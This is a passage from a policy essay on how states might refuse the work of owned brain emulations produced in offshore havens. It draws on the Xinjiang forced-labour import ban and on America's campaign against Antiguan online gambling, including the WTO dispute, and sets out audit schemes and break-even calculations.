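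The number of people in the system did not fall. China recorded more than 3 million labour transfers in 2025, the highest figure yet by the foundation's count. CSIS argues that it is unfair to expect an import law to end forced labour within three years, just as nobody calls a law against murder a failure because murders continue. That is a reasonable way to judge the law, but whether owners hold most emulations depends on how many they hold, and the American ban has so far had little visible effect on the number of people held. China's government can subsidise the companies that lose sales, which a small haven could not do for long.

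### Work with no mark of origin

Customs laboratories in Savannah, Los Angeles and New York can often tell where cotton grew by measuring isotopes, variants of chemical elements whose proportions differ from place to place. No laboratory test can show where solar-grade silicon came from, so officials depend on the seller's documents. They would have to do the same for the assessors' decisions, which, unlike silicon, can be copied and forwarded at no cost.

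Suppose the host sells its decisions to a consultancy in a third country that employs a few free emulations, and the consultancy resells them to the insurers under its own name. The consultancy could say that its own staff did the work, or that a computer program with no mind did. The insurers might believe either claim in good faith. In the KPMG survey, 68 percent of companies checked only their direct suppliers or those suppliers' suppliers, and a host could easily put three companies between itself and an insurer.

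The work might still contain clues to who did it. If a free copy of the assessor lived in the protecting state, she might recognise her own habits in a report, such as always asking about the age of the pipe before its material. But a host that expected this could use software to rewrite everything in a neutral style.

Designs and discoveries would be even harder to refuse. If owned emulations designed one component of a telephone, a rule with no minimum, like America's, would keep the whole telephone out. If they discovered a drug, the protecting state would have to refuse it to patients or accept a benefit from people it considers enslaved. It could admit the drug but refuse to patent it, so that anyone could make it and the owner would earn very little. The owner would then have a strong reason to name a human inventor.

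### Certificates, audits and the buyer's risk

A state could require proof that the emulation who did the work was free, instead of looking for signs that it was owned. The chip described earlier, which signs statements about the software it is running, could also sign the finished work. When a free assessor running on a registered machine completed a report, the chip would calculate a short fingerprint of the text and sign it together with the time and her registration number. A buyer could check the signature against a public register, and the check would fail if even one word of the report had been changed.

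The signature proves only that the report came out of a registered machine. An owned assessor could make the decision abroad and a free one could copy it into the report, much as a factory in a third country can sew a shirt from Xinjiang cotton. Inspectors could catch large frauds by comparing quantities. If a free assessor can decide 20 claims a day, ten of them can decide about 50,000 in a working year, so inspectors would have reason to investigate a consultancy that employed ten and certified 500,000. The certificate would also have to record how much computing each report used, because an emulation running at ten times human speed could legitimately decide ten times as many claims.

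A seller who says that ordinary software did the work would need a different audit. An inspector could choose past claims at random and have the seller rerun the program on them, using a computer with far too little memory to hold an emulation. If owned emulations had secretly decided one claim in ten, and the program gave different answers on those, a sample of 30 claims would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time. A dishonest seller could blame a mismatch on an old version of the program, but not often. Getting sellers in other countries to hand over valuable software at all would be difficult, so this audit would probably work only where the buyer was large enough to insist.

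That leaves the buyer as the easiest party to punish. An insurer, for example, has a licence, an office and directors who can be imprisoned. Suppose it saves $4 million a year by buying the assessors' decisions through a consultancy. If the chance of being caught is one in ten each year, the penalty has to exceed $40 million before the insurer loses money on average. A reward for informers would raise the chance of discovery, because an insurer cannot keep such a purchase secret from everyone in its claims department. Strict liability would also remove the excuse of not having asked, but it would sometimes punish an insurer that had asked carefully and been deceived. Insurers might respond by buying no emulation work from abroad at all, and free emulations in other countries would then lose those customers.

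### How America fought offshore gambling

In the late 1990s Antigua and Barbuda was one of the largest hosts of online gambling, and most of the customers were American. American prosecutors considered taking their bets illegal under the Wire Act of 1961. They charged Jay Cohen, a founder of an Antiguan betting company, in 1998 after FBI agents placed bets with it by telephone, and a court convicted him in 2000.

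Prosecutors could not reach most online gambling operators, so officials targeted payments to them instead. Card transactions often carry a code showing what the customer is buying, and a bank can refuse those coded as gambling. InternetNews' *eBay to PayPal Gamblers* mentions reports that card companies were rejecting 50 to 80 percent of gambling transactions. According to Mondaq's *Citibank Promises to Block Online Gambling Credit Card Charges*, Citibank, with about 12 percent of the American credit card market, did not agree to block them until 2002, when an investigation by New York's attorney general led it to do so. PayPal also stopped processing gambling payments. NETeller, a payment company that took no bets itself, later paid $136 million to avoid prosecution.

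Congress passed a law against payments to illegal gambling sites in 2006. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *The Illusion Economy* (2026) reports that shares in more than 90 percent of listed online gambling companies fell sharply the day after it passed, and that some firms lost up to 75 percent of their revenue.

According to The Register (2006), Antigua's gambling revenue fell from $90 million in 1999 to $20 million in 2005, and only 44 of the 200 companies that had registered there since 1994 were still operating. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Protecting US casinos from competition* (2003), which presents Antigua's side, says employment in the industry fell from about 5,000 to under 500.

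But Americans did not stop gambling. A World Trade Organization (WTO) arbitrator later assessed how much of Antigua's loss the United States had caused. The decision, WTO's *United States* (2007), notes that online gambling revenue from North America kept rising, as did the revenue of Antigua's Caribbean and Latin American competitors. The arbitrator concluded that American measures and rivals each caused part of Antigua's decline. The revenue figures mostly cover the years before the 2006 law, so they cannot show what that law achieved. Gambling and the Law's *The Real-World Impact Of The New Internet Gambling Act* says the law closed major operators and payment processors, but predicts that the rules for banks will have almost no effect on the average player.

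Blocking payments therefore ruined a particular host more reliably than it ended the trade. Insurers that buy emulation work would be easier to monitor than gamblers, millions of whom each made small payments from home. A country has perhaps a few hundred licensed insurers, and a regulator can audit them one by one. The insurers' payments would be harder to identify, however, because a payment to a casino has its own code, while a payment to a consultancy for "claims services" looks like any other. A protecting state would therefore get less help from banks than the United States did, and more from insurance regulators.

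### Antigua's complaint

Antigua took the United States to the WTO in 2003 over American gambling laws. In an agreement on trade in services, the United States had promised to open its market for "other recreational services (except sporting)". The WTO's judges read this as including gambling, though the United States said it had never meant to include it. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that these laws were "necessary to protect public morals", which the agreement allows. But the United States lost because it could not show that its ban on remote betting on horse races applied to American companies as well as foreign ones.

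A protecting state could face the same complaint if it had promised to open its market for computer services before emulations existed. Its best defence would probably be the morals exception. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the European Union could ban seal products because Europeans objected to how hunters killed seals, including in other countries, though it found fault with exceptions that favoured some hunters. Concern for people in a foreign data centre seems at least as strong a moral reason. But the state would have to treat domestic and foreign companies equally. If it gave domestic owners five years to free their emulations but refused foreign owners' work at once, it would repeat the mistake over horse racing.

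Antigua won little. It asked for the right to withdraw $3.4 billion a year in trade benefits from the United States, which replied that the loss was at most $500,000 a year. The arbitrator set the figure at $21 million. Antigua imports too few American services to retaliate in kind without hurting itself, so the WTO let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Antigua to Retaliate Against US by Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013). Antigua chose to negotiate, but its government said one American offer was worth less than $2 million, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2017). By January 2025 it had received nothing, and an Antiguan official said on the radio that a settlement might take almost "another generation", according to Jamaica Observer (2025).

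Trade law would therefore give a small haven little leverage over a large protecting state, even if the haven won its case. If the United States or China were the permissive country, its retaliation could be large enough to make a protecting state reconsider.

### When moving offshore stops paying

Suppose, as before, that each assessor's work sells for $100,000 a year. A free assessor costs the firm $80,000, out of which she pays for her own hardware, so the firm keeps $20,000. If owning assessors abroad cuts that labour cost by a quarter, each one costs $60,000 and the firm keeps $40,000. This doubles its profit on each assessor, so it can lose half its customers and still earn the same total profit.

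In general, if *L* is the cost of a free assessor, *s* the share of that cost that ownership saves, and *m* the profit on a free assessor, moving stops paying once the share of customers closed off exceeds

*sL* ÷ (*m* + *sL*).

This assumes that the firm can run fewer assessors when customers leave and the remaining customers pay the same price. The table gives the break-even share for several cases where the work sells for $100,000.

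| Labour cost saved by owning | Profit of $5,000 on a free assessor | Profit of $20,000 | Profit of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 90 percent | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| 25 percent | 83 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| 5 percent | 49 percent | 17 percent | 5 percent |

The United States and the European Union together produce a little over 40 percent of the world's output. If both refused the work of owned emulations, and customers were spread the same way as output, moving would stop paying in four of the nine cases. If resellers got a third of the forbidden work through, the share of customers lost would fall to about 29 percent, and moving would stop paying in only three cases.

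Firms that earn little from free emulations are the hardest to deter, because they have little to lose. But if many owners move abroad, they will undercut one another until most of the saving goes to their customers. Insurers in protecting states would then have higher costs than insurers in countries that allow them to buy the work of owned emulations, and would ask their governments for relief, as British sugar buyers did when slave-grown sugar was cheaper.

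The sum also holds only if the firm must choose between free and owned assessors. If it can use free ones for strict markets and owned ones for the rest, as the solar companies do with their silicon, it loses no customers, and even a 5 percent saving makes the foreign business worthwhile. To prevent this, the state would have to refuse all work, not just owned work, from any company that owns emulations anywhere, which is roughly how the American list of companies operates. Owners could respond by splitting the company in two. CSIS reports that some Chinese companies sold or closed their Xinjiang operations, and that some of those operations kept producing under new names and even supplied their former owners.

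A successful ban could endanger the assessors. If insurers stopped buying their work, the host would have no reason to pay for their computing and might delete them or leave them in storage. The protecting state could offer to take them in and waive the owner's penalties for a limited time. It could not confirm that the owner had kept no copies, but any copies would be worth much less because nobody could legally buy their work.

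### A haven that trades with itself

Foreign governments cannot block a haven's sales to customers inside its own borders. Suppose protecting states contain 60 percent of the haven's possible foreign customers. If the haven sells everything abroad, it loses 60 percent of its market when those states refuse the work. That exceeds the 50 percent limit in the table's middle case, so moving there is unprofitable. If the haven sells more than a sixth of its output at home, the loss falls below 50 percent and moving is profitable. The loss is 30 percent if it sells half its output at home, and 6 percent if it sells nine tenths at home.

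Hanson expects emulations to work mostly on producing the computers, energy and buildings that they themselves need. This would eventually bring a haven to this point, and sooner if it grew faster. By then, refusing to buy would mainly keep the protecting state's own money out of the business.

A haven that doesn't make its own chips has to pay for imported ones. If its imports cost a fifth of its output, it has to sell about that much abroad, borrow, or persuade foreigners to invest. It could sell to the remaining 40 percent of foreign customers, but they might not want to buy that much claims assessment. Owners who live in protecting states would also have trouble using their profits, because their banks would have to ask where the money came from. These owners could avoid the problem by moving to the haven and spending the money there.
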